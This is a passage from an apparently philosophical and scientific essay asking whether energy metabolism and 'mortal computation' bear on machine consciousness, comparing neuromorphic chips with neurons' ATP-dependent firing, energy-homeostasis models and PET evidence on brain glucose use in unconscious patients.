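On such a chip, a neuron that fired as rarely as those in the cortex would waste most of the static power, because it would convey very little information for the energy spent keeping it available. This calculation is only a rough guide, since engineers usually care about correct answers per joule, not bits per joule. But it shows that copying the brain's activity statistics is different from copying its efficiency. A designer who wanted the brain's efficiency would have to start from the chip's own energy costs, because the brain's activity evolved under the energy costs of cells.

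Training with an energy penalty comes closer to this if the penalty reflects the chip's actual energy use. It can then reproduce the logic of an efficient code, not just its typical firing rate. But once training ends, the weights stay fixed and unnecessary spikes are no longer penalized.

On the finished chip, an unnecessary spike to 100 neurons turns about 2.4 nanojoules into heat. The owner pays a higher electricity bill or has to charge the battery sooner. A design that wastes a lot of energy may also sell badly, as a wasteful species may lose out to its competitors. But on mains power, a wasted spike doesn't reduce the energy available for the next one, and the chip has nothing to restore afterwards. A neuron has to restore its ion balance after every spike, useful or not, using ATP from the same limited supply that keeps the cell alive.

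## Whether efficiency shows that the material matters

A chip can be efficient without being under the metabolic pressure that keeps a neuron's energy use low. But some philosophers argue from efficiency that a mind depends on what it is made of, because materials differ greatly in the energy they need for the same processing. They reject substrate independence, the thesis that thinking can occur in any material that supports the right organisation. If they are right, a chip that saves energy by working more like nervous tissue might also be a better candidate for a mind.

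### Thagard on energy and substrates

The philosopher Paul Thagard (2021), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, argues in four steps:

1. Information processing in the real world depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on material substrates.
3. So information processing depends on material substrates.
4. So substrate independence is false.

Thagard admits that the argument is not strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not be transitive, meaning that A could depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. By "A depends on B" he means that changes in B cause important changes in A. Whether a pocket calculator gives an answer, for example, depends on its energy supply, and how much energy it needs depends on its components. But it gives 56 for 7 × 8 whether the components are transistors or vacuum tubes.

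The argument therefore needs cases in which differences in energy use change the processing itself. Thagard offers speed as an example. Fast processing takes more energy, and an animal that is too slow to recognise predators won't survive. He also cites an estimate by Eliasmith and Stewart that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers, about the output of a nuclear power plant. No animal could power such a brain, but a power plant could, so the estimate shows only that a silicon mind would use a lot of energy.

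Thagard also uses neuromorphic chips as evidence that energy use depends on the substrate. They are weak evidence because most of them are made of the same silicon as ordinary processors and save energy by arranging memory, arithmetic and communication differently. A defender of substrate independence can accept that this arrangement matters.

Godfrey-Smith objected to the thought experiment about replacing neurons with chips one at a time, arguing that no chip would do exactly a neuron's job. Thagard objects that chips are much larger than the groups of neurons they would replace, work on a different timescale, and run on electricity instead of glucose. He compares the chips to artificial hearts. Surgeons first implanted the Jarvik heart in 1982, but decades later such devices are still only temporary replacements, because of immune rejection, wear and the need for power.

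An artificial heart does pump blood, though, which suggests that a function can carry over to a new material even when the new part fits badly into an old body. The philosopher David Chalmers also allows the replacement circuits to sit outside the skull and communicate with the brain by a transmission link, so they don't have to be small enough to fit inside.

Thagard concludes, fairly modestly, that substrate independence fails in important real cases and that nobody should simply assume that human thought can move into a computer. He is less convincing when he suggests that the mechanisms of consciousness might depend on the brain's particular kind of energy because they use so much of it. A process can need a lot of energy without needing a particular kind. For example, heating a house takes a lot of energy, but gas and electricity warm it equally well.

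To reach a conclusion about consciousness, the argument would need a premise that a system's energy flows matter beyond how much energy it uses. Ganesh (2020) proposes one in *A Non-equilibrium Thermodynamic Framework Of Consciousness*. Ganesh's view, constrained functionalism, is that only some physical realisations of a function could be conscious, and that thermodynamic conditions help determine which. These conditions are a hypothesis, and they apply to any material, so a silicon system could in principle meet them.

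### Practical medium independence

Chirimuuta sets aside what is possible in principle and asks what is feasible. A system's abilities are practically medium independent if some formal description of the system meets two conditions:

- People could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material, such as silicon instead of living cells.
- The description is rich enough to account for all the abilities that observers have found in the system.

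"Feasibly" means with resources that humans can reasonably expect to have, without unrealistic new technology. Most existing computers are feasible in this sense. Artificial neural networks that model brain areas are feasible to run, but they leave out the chemistry and reproduce only some of the brain's abilities. A simulation of every molecule might reproduce all of them, but it would need far too much computing power.

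Chirimuuta's argument that the brain fails the test starts from efficiency. Suppose you use your forearm to send signals. If only "up" and "down" count, each position carries one bit, but if an observer can tell 16 angles apart, each carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The second code is more efficient, but a slight tremor can corrupt it, and a lamp that only switches on and off can't reproduce its 16 signals.

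In general, a code that moves easily between materials has to ignore most of each material's properties. This wastes the information those properties could carry, and it takes resources to stop them from interfering, which is why a laptop has a fan. Chirimuuta argues that such a code was too wasteful to evolve in the brain, and that the brain's signalling evolved instead from chemical reactions that cells already had. The brain's abilities would then depend on so many details of living cells that no other material could feasibly reproduce them.

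The evidence on sparse coding supports the premise that evolution favoured energy-efficient brains. It is harder to establish how many of the brain's details its abilities require. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists have not settled this, and cites a study in which an extremely simplified model of the visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. It is also unclear whether simulating the brain's details would exceed only today's energy supply or would require resources on a cosmic scale. Chirimuuta suggests that estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a neural circuit's chemistry could help to settle this.

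Chirimuuta concludes that human-like general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware, and includes consciousness among the abilities such an intelligence would have. But a machine could lack some human abilities and have others. The argument gives no particular reason to think that consciousness is one of the abilities that need the chemistry.

Analog neuromorphic chips exploit the physics of their transistors, as Mead proposed, so they have some of the brain's energy efficiency, but they get it from a different material. An engineer who exploited silicon as thoroughly as evolution exploited cells might produce a very efficient chip that was less like a brain in its details, because silicon has different physical properties. Chirimuuta thinks the only feasible way to achieve human-like intelligence is through synthetic biology and artificial life.

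Even so, practical medium dependence doesn't require a system to maintain itself. Chirimuuta expects quantum computers, which don't repair their own parts, to be practically medium dependent because no classical machine could match their speed.

### Computation that dies with its hardware

Hinton's 2022 idea of mortal computation ties a program even more closely to its material, because the values a network learns work only on the device it was trained on. In ordinary computing, which Hinton called immortal, the same program runs on any suitable machine, so what a network has learned can outlast the machine it was trained on.

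For example, a factory might make cheap analog chips whose connections all vary slightly. One connection passes 1.2 times the intended current on chip A, but 0.8 times on chip B. To get an effective weight of 0.6, chip A needs a setting of 0.5 and chip B needs 0.75. Copying A's setting to B would give a weight of only 0.4. With millions of connections and unknown variations, A's settings would be useless on B, which would have to learn its own.

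In return, manufacturers no longer have to make identical chips, and the chips can compute with low-energy analog physics. In *Artificial consciousness*, the philosopher Wanja Wiese (2024) quotes Hinton's suggestion that this might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

*Brain Organoid Computing* (2025) notes that analog electronics may be mortal in this sense because devices unavoidably vary. Digital neuromorphic chips such as TrueNorth and Loihi 2 are not mortal, since engineers can copy a network exactly from one chip to another. Saving energy also does not always require mortality. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, attribute much of the expected saving to processing data inside memory. Loihi 2 similarly stores its weights beside its circuits, yet its networks can still be copied.

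### Uncopyable and able to die

Hinton calls a computation "mortal" if it can't be copied. The word makes the computation sound like an organism, but an organism is mortal because it can die. An analog chip that keeps its settings in permanent memory can be mortal in Hinton's sense and still work after a long time without power. A bacterium can die, but it copies itself whenever it divides.

| System | Can someone copy what it has learned to another device? | Does it fall apart if its own activity stops for good? |
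|---|---|---|
| Digital neuromorphic chip | Yes | No |
| Analog chip with unknown variations | Only by training the other device | No |
| Human brain | No | Yes |

Ororbia and Friston try to bring the two senses together. They define a mortal computer as one with a boundary, needs that affect whether it persists, a form of homeostasis, and hardware and software designed for each other. They distinguish three classes. A homeostatic mortal computer corrects departures from its limits, an allostatic one also anticipates them, and an autopoietic one can also repair and replicate itself. All three therefore have to regulate themselves, but only the autopoietic class has to rebuild its hardware.

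They are not entirely consistent about this, because they also say self-production is necessary to characterise a mortal computer fully. Ororbia's contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) also includes repair and a "prime directive" to preserve the system's identity. The energy argument doesn't support these extra requirements, since a chip can process data inside its memory without repairing anything.

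Ororbia and Friston give an example of what hardware that could die might be like. The cybernetician Gordon Pask passed current between platinum electrodes in a dish of acidic solution, and threads of iron grew between them. A thread that stopped carrying current dissolved back into the solution. If the wires of a neuromorphic chip behaved like this, switching the chip off would destroy it.

### Kleiner's argument that consciousness must be mortal

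Computational functionalism seems friendly to conscious AI, but Johannes Kleiner, in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, tries to show that it implies the opposite. Kleiner calls a computation immortal if it is a combination of instructions from a fixed set, such as those built into a processor. In outline, the argument is:

1. If computational functionalism is true, every system capable of a given experience, such as pain, can carry out a certain computation, c*.
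2. Any system that can carry out an immortal computation can also carry out the instructions that make it up.
3. Some conscious animals cannot carry out the instructions of any processor, because nobody can program them.
4. So c* is not immortal, and consciousness is a mortal computation.

Step 2 is doubtful. An old traffic light might use a rotating switch to cycle through red, green and amber, and a programmer could make a processor produce the same sequence. The switch can't carry out the processor's instructions, so step 2 implies that the switch and the program perform different computations. Kleiner can accept this, because he distinguishes a computation from the function it computes. But a functionalist can then say that consciousness depends only on what the switch and the program have in common.

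The proof also changes what "mortal" means. It assumes that people can program every Turing computation, meaning any computation the standard mathematical model of a computer can perform, and that all programs are immortal. So only a computation outside that model can be mortal. Hinton's uncopyable chips might not count as mortal under this definition, because everything they do could be a Turing computation even if their settings are useless on other chips.

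Kleiner gives a different proof in *Consciousness Requires Mortal Computation*, which calls a computation immortal within a class of systems if every system in the class can run it. If c* were immortal among computer processors, every processor would be capable of the experience. Kleiner assumes that some are not, on the grounds that functionalism would otherwise be trivial, and concludes that no AI on today's processors can be conscious. But a functionalist can say that any sufficiently powerful processor could feel pain if it ran the right program, just as any could play chess. That would not make every laptop conscious, because most would be running something else.

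Kleiner allows that an immortal computation might be able to realise a mortal one, in which case programs could still be conscious. If the argument did succeed, it would favour hardware like the 64-core chip that Kleiner cites as a step towards mortal AI. That chip computes inside its memory with a mixture of analog and digital circuits, but a chip of this kind would still not have to maintain itself.

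### Causal flow inside a computer

Wiese starts from the free energy principle, which is also part of Seth's argument. He assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness in living organisms, and asks what else an artificial system might need. He derives four properties that conscious organisms share:

- Their hardware strongly constrains their computations.
- Their computations use relatively little energy.
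- The causal flow of their computations matches the causal flow of their physical states.
- Their computations help to keep them in existence.

Wiese denies that energy efficiency is necessary for consciousness. Efficiency helps animals survive, which explains why conscious animals have it, but a computer with a large power supply could do without it. He also doubts that tight hardware constraints are necessary. Consciousness may have evolved several times in different kinds of body, and ordinary computers are constrained by their hardware too.

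He finds causal flow more promising. In an animal, the world affects the sense organs, which affect the brain, and the brain acts on the world through the muscles. A conventional computer that simulates all this stores the states of the world, sense organs and brain as numbers in memory. To update the brain's state, the processor reads the relevant numbers, calculates a new one and writes it back. The stored states therefore affect one another only through the processor.

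To show why this might matter, Wiese imagines detaching a brain from its body. A surgeon could in principle connect the same brain, or a silicon replacement, to a new body without changing its internal structure. Nobody could do this with the part of a conventional computer that simulates a brain, because the same processor and memory also simulate everything else. A critic can reply that copying the simulated brain's software into a robot is enough. Wiese admits he has no decisive answer.

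Wiese notes that computing in memory can allow more direct causal interaction, which gives neuromorphic hardware an advantage here. In BrainScaleS-2, analog neurons act on one another through physical currents and pulses, whereas SpiNNaker's ARM cores are small conventional processors that each simulate many neurons, so much of the conventional architecture remains inside each core.

Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, describes a similar advantage, which is that neuromorphic techniques would make AI systems more "enbrained." A system is enbrained to the extent that dedicated hardware carries out each major part of its algorithm over time. Human brains are fairly enbrained, since the visual cortex, for instance, remains devoted mainly to vision, whereas an ordinary processor uses the same circuits for many unrelated jobs. Shiller's example of a simple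 enbrained system is a chip built only for mining Bitcoin, and that chip does nothing to keep itself in existence.

An organism's computations help it continue to exist, and this is the property closest to metabolic views. Neuromorphic chips lack it because their circuits persist whether or not they compute. Wiese thinks that this requirement may be too strong for artificial consciousness and that anyone who imposes it needs to give a further argument.

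### Whether an emulation would be enough

*Feasibility of a Personal Neuromorphic Emulation* (2024) defends the contrary view that a sufficiently accurate neuromorphic emulation of someone's brain could reconstruct that person's mind. It identifies the mind with the brain's developing pattern of connections and argues that this pattern can be fully described as information, which a computer made of another material could implement. On this view, if a computation seems inseparable from its hardware, the description of it must be incomplete.

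This is a good reply to the claim that brains cannot be copied. In the analog chip example, an engineer who measured the factors of 1.2 and 0.8 could correct the settings, and A's knowledge would transfer to B. Measuring a brain this precisely is far harder. The proposal would simplify the task by modelling columns of cortex instead of billions of individual neurons, but it would still require models several orders of magnitude more detailed than those available. Chirimuuta questions whether simplified models in general are detailed enough, and the same question applies to models of columns.

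The reply doesn't address the demand for self-maintenance. Ideally, the proposal would include the body's homeostatic controls, but an emulated blood-sugar level would be a number in memory, like the glucose level of a norn. A defender of emulation can answer that consciousness needs only the pattern of regulation, not a body that is actually at risk.

In that case, the hardware's efficiency would affect only the cost of running the emulation. A wasteful supercomputer running the same emulation would be as good a candidate for consciousness as a neuromorphic chip. Someone who thinks that only the chip could be conscious needs a reason other than efficiency, such as Wiese's condition on causal flow, which a chip could meet even while using a great deal of power.

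## Whether energy use acts back on the activity that causes it

Firing uses ATP, and a living neuron that runs short of ATP fires differently. This energy-to-dynamics feedback is the best defence of the idea that limited energy is still part of how brains compute, and not only an influence on how they evolved. An emulated brain would lack this feedback. It would go through the same states on wasteful hardware as on efficient hardware, because the energy it uses has no effect on what it computes.

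### Four links between activity and energy

A small model separates this feedback from other relations between activity and energy. Let x be a system's activity, such as its firing rate, and let e be the energy in its store. Activity uses energy at a rate c(x), upkeep uses energy at a rate m whether or not the system is active, and the supply s(x) may depend on activity too. Then

dx/dt = f(x, e)

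de/dt = s(x) − c(x) − m

and the system's parts begin to fail if e falls below a minimum.

| Link | In the model | Example in an animal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity changes energy use (activity-dependent draw) | c depends on x | A spike makes the sodium-potassium pump use more ATP |
| The energy state changes activity (energy-to-dynamics feedback) | f depends on e | A neuron short of ATP fires less |
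| Activity brings in energy (self-provisioning) | s depends on x | A shrew hunts and eats |
| Energy sustains the parts | The parts fail below a minimum e | A neuron without ATP dies |

The last link is only part of self-production, which also requires the system's own activity to make and repair the parts.

Suppose a system's full energy store holds 100 units and its parts fail when the store drops below 40. The supply adds 10 units a second, upkeep uses 4, and each unit of activity uses 1 unit a second, so the system can sustain an activity of 6. If its input drives activity to 9 and there is no feedback from the energy level to activity, the store loses 3 units a second and the parts start to fail after 20 seconds.

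Now suppose that activity falls in proportion to the store, so x = 9 × e/100. The system then settles at an activity of 6 with about 67 units left. This feedback protects the parts, but it would not do so if the input required an activity above 15, because the store would then settle below 40.

### Why a regulated supply removes the feedback

An event-driven chip has the first link, from activity to energy use, because each spike makes circuits switch. Its power supply normally prevents the second, from energy use back to activity. A voltage regulator adjusts the current it passes to keep the voltage it delivers close to a fixed reference. When a burst of spikes doubles the current a chip draws, the regulator delivers the extra current at almost the same voltage, and small capacitors near the circuits supply current until it responds. The energy available to the next spike hardly changes,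 so in practice f depends only on x.

Designers of digital chips also make the results insensitive to the small voltage changes that remain. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so designers allow enough time for every signal to arrive even at the lowest voltage they expect. Otherwise, a network might give different answers after a busy period, which would make it hard to test and its results hard to reproduce on another chip. Throttling, in which a controller slows a chip that is too hot or short of power, is a deliberate exception.

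A chip has only a weak form of the third link. Its regulator supplies more energy when the chip is busier, but the chip's activity does not help obtain that energy. Static power keeps the circuits ready to operate but does not maintain them. The parts survive without it, so the fourth link is missing.

### Channels that close when ATP is plentiful

Many neurons have ATP-sensitive potassium channels, pores in the cell membrane that ATP keeps closed. When a neuron uses ATP faster than it makes it, ATP falls and ADP, the molecule left when ATP gives up its energy, builds up. The channels then open and potassium flows out. This makes the inside of the cell more negative, so the neuron needs more input to fire. According to *Loss of SUR1 and Kir6.2 ATP-sensitive potassium channel subunits*, this helps prevent metabolic overload.

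Karagiannis, Gallopin and colleagues (2021) tested these channels in slices of cortex from young rats in *Lactate is an energy substrate for rodent cortical neurons*. Drugs that open and close the channels changed the electrical properties of all 63 neurons they examined. They then injected current into 16 neurons to keep them firing about four times a second, and changed the fuel in the surrounding fluid. Cutting glucose from 10 millimolar to 2.5 millimolar, about its normal level in the brain, had no significant effect. Adding 15 millimolar lactate, another fuel, roughly doubled the firing rate.

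The channels explain the increase. Neurons take up lactate and use it to make ATP, which closes the channels and makes firing easier. A drug that opens the channels cancelled the effect, and neurons from mice that lacked a gene for the channel showed no significant increase. But the effect was significant only when lactate was above 5 millimolar, the top of the brain's normal resting range, and activity at most doubles the brain's lactate. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the mechanism than for its importance in everyday brain activity.

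KATP channels seem to do very little in some healthy neurons. Martínez-François, Fernández-Agüera and colleagues (2018) studied mouse neurons from the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, in *BAD and KATP channels regulate neuron excitability and epileptiform activity*. In normal mice the channels were open only about 0.05% of the time, and blocking them did not change how the neurons fired. Mice without a protein called BAD burn less glucose and more ketone bodies, fuels made from fat. More of the channels in their neurons were open, and the neurons fired less until a drug blocked the channels. Brain slices from these mice also spent less time in seizure-like activity.

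The difference between the two studies may come from the type of neuron or from the workload. Karagiannis and colleagues kept their neurons firing throughout the test, which uses more ATP than a brief pulse of current does.

### How the brain keeps its ATP steady

ATP often stays level in healthy neurons, which leaves ATP-sensitive channels little to respond to. *Perfect energy stability in neurons* (Barros and Baeza-Lehnert, 2019) describes experiments in which excitatory signals tripled neurons' ATP consumption without changing their ATP level. Production rose to match consumption from one second to the next. The sodium-potassium pump itself seems to trigger the extra production, though the mechanism is unknown.

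Other cells help supply neurons with fuel. When a brain region becomes more active, its blood vessels deliver more blood (neurovascular coupling). Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, take up glucose from the blood and release lactate, which neurons can use for energy. Researchers disagree about how much neurons rely on this lactate and how much glucose they process themselves. In the model, either route makes s rise along with c, so e barely changes.

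This buffering has limits. *Cognitive demand as a neurometabolic stress test in diabetes-associated cognitive impairment* reports that ATP may remain stable under normal workloads but can fall after a delay when large amounts of sodium enter a neuron. Neuronal ATP also falls after a seizure, according to *Dynamics of Neuronal and Astrocytic Energy Molecules in Epilepsy*. *Intracellular ATP levels in mouse cortical excitatory neurons varies with sleep–wake states* found that even in healthy mice, ATP rose with arousal and fell during REM sleep, although blood flow and glucose metabolism increase in that state.

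A neuron uses the same pool of ATP for signaling and upkeep. Bishop and Nasuto argue that its capacity to fire therefore depends directly on its metabolic state at each moment. They also describe a slower effect outside the cell, where released ATP breaks down into adenosine, which mostly inhibits neurons. A neuron's response thus depends partly on its recent energy use. They contrast this with standard hardware, whose computational states depend on the program and input, not on the machine's past energy use.

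The contrast between organisms and neuromorphic chips is real, but less sharp than has been suggested. If ATP hardly varies in a healthy neuron, its moment-to-moment effect on firing will usually be small. A defender of the contrast can reply that a steady level is compatible with strong feedback. A good thermostat keeps a room at an even temperature by adjusting the heater in response to small changes, and a neuron's firing could similarly depend on ATP even if ATP rarely changes much.

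However, a chip also depends on its voltage in this sense, because its circuits will make errors if the voltage falls far enough. The more important difference is that ATP-sensitive channels respond to a shortage by reducing the activity that uses ATP, which helps to end the shortage. Errors in a digital circuit don't tend to restore its power supply.

### Spikes that use up surplus energy

A neuron might also need to respond to having too much energy. Many neurons fire without any obvious input, which seems wasteful if spikes exist only to carry information. Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), in *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis*, propose that some of these spikes protect the cell. Their argument goes as follows:

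1. Mitochondria, the structures that make most of a neuron's ATP, pass electrons along a chain of proteins and use the energy released to turn ADP into ATP.
2. If a neuron receives little input, it uses little ATP, and the supply of ADP runs low.
3. ATP production then stalls, and electrons held up on the chain escape. They form reactive oxygen species, molecules that can damage the cell.
4. A spike makes the pumps use ATP. This produces ADP, which lets the electrons move again.

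Reactive oxygen also increases when a neuron is very active, because more electrons pass along the chain. Its level is therefore lowest at a moderate rate of energy use. Chintaluri and Vogels propose that neurons fire extra spikes when their energy use is below this rate and suppress spikes when it is above.

One test of the idea used a simulated network of 10,000 neurons. When the outside input was switched off, activity collapsed. Energy use then fell, which made the neurons more excitable, and a few fired and set off the others. The network could keep itself active in this way without any input, although activity sometimes paused briefly between bursts.

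Neurons that control sleep in fruit flies provide some biological support. When a fly goes without sleep, reactive oxygen builds up in these neurons. This alters a potassium channel so that the voltage recovers faster after a spike, the neurons fire more, and the fly falls asleep. But Chintaluri and Vogels acknowledge that nobody has observed reactive oxygen rising in neurons when energy use is low, although this happens in other cells.

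Their clearest prediction is that silencing Purkinje cells, neurons of the cerebellum that fire spontaneously, would raise ATP and reactive oxygen and make the cells die sooner. One earlier result does not fit easily with this. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* (Vergara, Jaramillo-Riveri and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which ATP stayed constant in the terminals of cultured neurons after a toxin stopped them firing. The experiment used different cells and was not a test of the theory, but it shows that silencing neurons does not always produce surplus ATP.

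If the theory is right, the feedback is distinct from energy efficiency. An engineer maximizing correct answers per joule would remove a spike that carried no information, but a neuron might need that spike to avoid damage. That need would connect the second link to the fourth.

### Less precise vision in food-restricted mice

If limited energy shapes the brain's code, changing an animal's food supply should change the code. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, tested this in adult male mice. They restricted one group's food for two to three weeks, until the animals were at 85% of their original weight. Both groups ate until full before each recording, so any difference between them was more likely to reflect long-term scarcity than immediate hunger.

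The researchers recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while awake mice watched a film of natural scenes. In food-restricted mice, the excitatory currents that flow into neurons at synapses were 29% smaller, so the pumps that reverse these currents needed an estimated 29% less ATP. A fluorescent ATP sensor supported this estimate. When the researchers blocked ATP production, ATP ran down more slowly in the food-restricted mice, which means their neurons were using less of it.

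The neurons still fired as often as before. Their resting voltage had moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the firing threshold, and their electrical resistance had risen by 22%, so a given current changed their voltage more. Smaller currents could therefore trigger the same number of spikes.

These changes made vision less precise. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. Because the voltage was closer to the threshold and more variable, random fluctuations more often triggered spikes when the edge was at another angle. A typical neuron responded to a 32% broader range of angles, and the mice became worse at telling similar patterns apart.

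This supports the idea that energy affects coding. When food was scarce, these neurons saved energy at their synapses rather than by firing fewer spikes, as a theory based only on the energy of spikes would have predicted. Saving at synapses makes sense because they account for about half the signalling energy in the revised budget for rodent cortex, while spikes account for only about a fifth. If all the synapses in that budget saved 29%, total signalling energy would fall by roughly 15%.

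Food-restricted mice had less leptin, a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to the body's fat, and giving them leptin restored the precision of their visual coding. The neurons apparently responded to this signal about the body's reserves, and the feedback did not depend on their running out of ATP. The result may not apply to all mice, since *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* reports that the cortex's response to food restriction differs between the sexes.

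### Models that include an energy store

Vergara and colleagues give energy a much larger role. They propose an energy homeostasis principle, in which neurons tend to keep ATP at a set level and this tendency drives changes in their connections and, ultimately, behaviour. If ATP falls below the set level, the neuron makes more, uses less, or both. Because incoming signals use energy, a neuron can reduce its consumption by weakening its synapses. Each neuron's adjustments then change the demands on the neurons it connects to.

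One proposed experiment would test whether neurons' energy use acts back on their firing. A drug would make cultured neurons fire more for 48 hours, and neurons normally return to their usual rate within that time. If energy drives the return, partly blocking ATP production should make it happen sooner, which there would be no particular reason to expect if firing rates adjusted for some other reason. There is some evidence for the principle, since neurons contain enzymes that respond to low energy and can limit the strengthening of synapses. The further claim that energy regulation could explain behaviour is much more speculative.

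Some of the same researchers later built the idea into a simulated spiking network. Jaras, Orchard and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the role of local metabolic constraints on the structure and activity*, gave each of 500 neurons an energy level A, expressed as a percentage of normal. Leaving out the resting terms, which cancel, it follows

dA/dt = K(100 − A) − C,

where K sets how quickly the neuron replaces lost energy and C is the energy used by its own spikes and by incoming signals.

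In the network, low energy prevents a neuron from fully resetting its voltage after a spike, so the neuron starts closer to its threshold and fires again sooner. This makes an energy shortage worse, and is the opposite of what ATP-sensitive channels do. Low energy also limits learning, because connections between excitatory neurons strengthen less when the receiving neuron is short of energy.

The effect on learning is what stabilises the network. The model multiplies each strengthening by exp(−η(100 − A)/100), where η is the sensitivity to low energy, while the corresponding factor for weakening is a constant, α. The two balance on average when the exponential equals α, which gives

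A = 100(1 + ln α/η).

With α = 0.5 and η = 50, this level is about 98.6%. Above it, connections grow stronger and use more energy, while below it they weaken and the neuron recovers.

Without either effect, the neurons fired at close to their maximum of 125 spikes a second and their energy fell to about 75%. With the feedback, the network usually settled near the predicted level. When Jaras and colleagues cut K to 70% of normal, the energy level stayed the same but firing fell from roughly 90–110 spikes a second to 50–90. At 50%, some neurons went silent, which let the others balance their energy. At 10%, the network oscillated without settling.

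The simulation therefore has the first two links but not the fourth, because no part breaks when energy runs low. Jaras and colleagues do not analyze what happens as A approaches zero. Their simulated energy store is a number in an ordinary computer's memory.

### What would count as the feedback on a chip

An engineer could run the same equations on a neuromorphic chip, giving each artificial neuron an energy variable that fell with every spike and changed its later firing. But the variable would not measure the energy in the chip's own supply. Updating it would use extra electricity, so a neuron could save energy in the simulation while the chip used more. An engineer could also link the variable to a battery gauge, so that firing became less precise as the battery ran down. The variable would then signal the level of a real reserve, as leptin does.

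Voltage droop is a physical form of this feedback, in which a chip's activity changes its power supply and that change alters the activity. The wires that carry power across a chip have some resistance, so a burst of spikes briefly lowers the voltage nearby. A current of 10 milliamps through 1 ohm lowers it by 10 millivolts. In analog circuits, where current can depend exponentially on the controlling voltage, a change of that size can alter the current by roughly a third if it reaches a transistor's input.

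Voltage droop fits metabolic views poorly. It may increase or decrease firing depending on the circuit's layout, and the voltage recovers almost as soon as the current falls. Designers treat it as an error and try to remove it. Even so, droop would meet the criterion of a metabolic view that requires only physical feedback between energy and activity.

A third option is to give each artificial neuron its own small energy store. Suppose it ran on a 10-picofarad capacitor charged to 1 volt, which holds 5 picojoules. If each spike used 1 picojoule and the supply added 10 picojoules a second, the neuron could fire a short burst but could not sustain more than ten spikes a second. Its recent activity would restrict what it could do next, as in a biological neuron whose ATP production had reached its maximum. Whole devices that run on capacitors already face a similar limit.

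This design would resemble a neuron with limited ATP more closely than a software variable or accidental voltage droop does. It would still lack the fourth link, because running out of charge doesn't damage the capacitor, and the circuit works again once the capacitor recharges.

### Whether a simulated store is enough

The case for a simulated store begins with the equation dx/dt = f(x, e), which doesn't specify what e is made of. If a chip's energy variable affects its spikes just as ATP affects a neuron's, the activity unfolds in the same way. The variable consists of charges in memory circuits, which physically cause later spikes to occur or not, however people describe the chip. Kanai makes the same point about how a chip's voltages affect one another.

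Experiments in animals also show that neural activity can follow an energy signal even when the signal does not match the energy store it normally reflects. Karagiannis and colleagues used a drug to open ATP-sensitive channels, and the neurons became less excitable even though they had not run short of ATP. Leptin restored precise vision in mice whose food had been restricted. If consciousness depends only on how activity unfolds, an accurate simulated signal should be enough.

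The objection to a simulated energy store is that it doesn't power the activity. Setting the variable to zero stops the simulated neuron, but the chip still has power, and a single instruction can restore the variable to 100%. Unplugging the chip stops all activity, even if the variable was at 100%. In a biological neuron, the ATP that affects the ion channels also powers the ion pumps, so the cell cannot run out of ATP for one while keeping plenty for the other.

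False signals also have consequences in organisms. Starved fruit flies switch off the pathways they need to form long-term memories. Padamsey and colleagues report that switching these pathways back on restored the flies' memory but made them less likely to survive. Giving a simulated neuron a false energy reading may change its behaviour, but it does not use up anything the neuron needs to stay intact.

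Bishop and Nasuto generalize the objection. They argue that a simulated storm is not a storm because it is a different physical process, and that consciousness likewise requires the relevant process itself, not a model of it. They are right about storms, which consist of moving air and water. But the argument settles the question about consciousness only if we already know that the relevant process is metabolism. If that process is a pattern of causes and effects, a chip could have the pattern itself, just as a computer really does add numbers.

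The neuron with its own capacitor avoids the objection to simulation, because its energy store is physical and powers its spikes. Milinkovic and Aru might count this as progress, because energy would shape the computation directly, with no clean division between program and hardware. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires something to be at stake has little reason to prefer the capacitor to a software variable that tracks energy, because neither design would lose any of its parts if its store ran out.

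## What brain metabolism shows about consciousness

Energy and activity affect each other in single neurons. They also vary together across the whole brain, which usually uses less glucose when a person is unconscious. The evidence comes from sleepers, surgical patients and people with severe brain injuries. But a brain needs less fuel when it does less, so low energy use could be a cause of unconsciousness, an effect, or both.

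### Sleep, anaesthesia and coma

*How Energy Supports Our Brain to Yield Consciousness* (Chen and Zhang, 2021) reports that whole-brain glucose use typically falls by 55% under general anaesthesia and by 60% in coma. It falls less in non-REM sleep, which includes deep sleep. The fall was 23% in one study and ranges from 12% to 44% across scanning studies. In REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams, the cortex is about as active as in waking.

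However, high energy use does not guarantee consciousness. The anaesthetic ketamine increases the brain's glucose use, and epileptic seizures increase it in some regions, yet people can lose consciousness in both cases.

The amount of ATP in neurons is an even poorer guide to consciousness than glucose use. Glucose use is a rate, while the ATP level is the amount present at a given moment. *Intracellular ATP levels in mouse cortical excitatory neurons varies with sleep–wake states* reports that the anaesthetic isoflurane lowers neuronal ATP in mice about as much as REM sleep does. If mice dream in REM sleep as people do, they can have similar ATP levels with or without conscious experience.

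### A threshold in patients with brain injuries

After a severe brain injury, some patients open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Doctors call this unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, or the vegetative state. Others are minimally conscious, showing slight or inconsistent signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes. The two conditions are hard to tell apart at the bedside.

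Stender, Mortensen and colleagues (2016), in *The Minimal Energetic Requirement of Sustained Awareness after Brain Injury*, used PET scans to trace a radioactive form of glucose and measure the brain's glucose use in 131 patients and 28 healthy people. To make the scans comparable, they measured each brain's uptake against that of unaffected tissue elsewhere in the head. They then averaged the result over the cortex of the better-preserved hemisphere.

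| Group | Number of people | Average glucose use in the cortex, as a share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 28 | 100% |
| Recovered from the minimally conscious state | 17 | 63% |
| Minimally conscious | 65 | 56% |
| Unresponsive | 49 | 38% |

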